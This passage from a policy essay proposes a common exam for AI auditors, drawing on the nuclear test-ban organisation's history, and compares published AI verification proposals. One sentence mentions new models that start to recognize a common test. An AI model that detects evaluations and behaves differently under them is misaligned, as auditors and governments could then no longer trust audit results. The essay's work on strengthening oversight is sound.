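**Nominations.** Governments could nominate auditors, but universities and non-profit groups should also be able to apply directly. Otherwise a government could keep its critics out of the exam. The CTBTO hires only citizens of signatory states, which gives countries a reason to sign. An exam for AI auditors should not have this rule, because it would shut out Chinese auditors if China stayed out of the treaty. A government could still refuse to let a particular auditor into the country, but it should have no say in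 the auditor's grade.

An immediate benefit would be a list of auditors with known scores, whom governments could hire for checks at home. Small countries without an AI institute would probably gain the most. Companies that signed the White House accord could use the list too, since they must hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. Members could also warn each other when a new model starts to recognize a common test.

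### How published proposals compare

Recent proposals for checking AI differ in how much they could do before governments agree on a treaty. The last column of this table is an inference from each proposal's design.

| Proposal | Who would do the checking | Could auditors qualify before a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) | States and bodies acting under a new treaty | Only if states set up a preparatory body |
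| Andersson Sundén and colleagues (2026) | An international inspectorate | Probably, but the plan leaves staffing for later |
| *Who Watches?* | National governments first, an international inspectorate later | Yes, while governments do the first checks |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) | Independent auditors working at defined levels of assurance | Yes, if developers or national laws give them access |

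The first two draw on the test ban mainly for how to monitor and inspect states. The order of steps in *Who Watches?* is closer to what the test-ban signatories did in 1996, because governments would prepare the international staff before relying on them.

A common exam for the staff of national institutes would fit this plan, but governments would have to let outsiders grade their experts. The CTBTO's signatories have never accepted a public pass mark for inspectors, and AI institutes that compete for influence may be just as reluctant. Publishing team scores without names in the first few rounds, as the CTBTO did for its first xenon tests, might persuade the institutes to take part.

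### The danger of certifying too early

Critics could object that the methods of AI auditing are too immature for any official standard. If governments wrote one, auditors would train for it and companies would prepare for it even after better methods appeared. The CTBTO's experience partly supports this worry, since in 2012 its staff were still citing the 1997 requirements for stations. That did little harm because the physics of earthquakes and explosions had not changed, whereas AI models change within months.

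The organizers can reduce this risk by setting requirements for results instead of methods. If a team passes by finding at least three quarters of the planted flaws, it can use any tool it likes. The organizers would still need to update the flaws regularly, because reusing old ones would favour older tools.

False assurance is the more serious danger. A minister may hear that qualified auditors have cleared a model and conclude that it is safe, whatever the certificate says about its limits. The people who run the exam may encourage this belief to show that their work is useful. After the exercise in Jordan, Zerbo overstated what the CTBTO could detect, even though his organization could draw on decades of physics.

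The best reply is that companies are hiring auditors anyway, and outsiders don't know how good those auditors are. An exam could create misplaced confidence, but it could also reduce it. If the best teams missed a third of the planted flaws, governments would learn not to rely on a clean audit.

This works only if the organizers publish the bad results. Members should agree before the first round to release the detection and false-alarm rates, even if every team fails. If they cannot agree, they should run the rounds as research, as the Group of Scientific Experts did, and issue no certificates.
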